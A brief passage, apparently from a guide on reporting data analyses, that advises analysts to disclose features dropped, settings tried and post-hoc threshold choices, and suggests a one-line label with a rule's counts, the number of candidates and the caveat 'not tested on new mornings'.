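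Only the analyst can supply some of the information, such as which features they dropped, which settings they tried and whether they chose the thresholds after looking at the classes. If there is room for only one line, the analyst can give the rule's counts and the number of candidates, as in the label suggested earlier, and add "not tested on new mornings".
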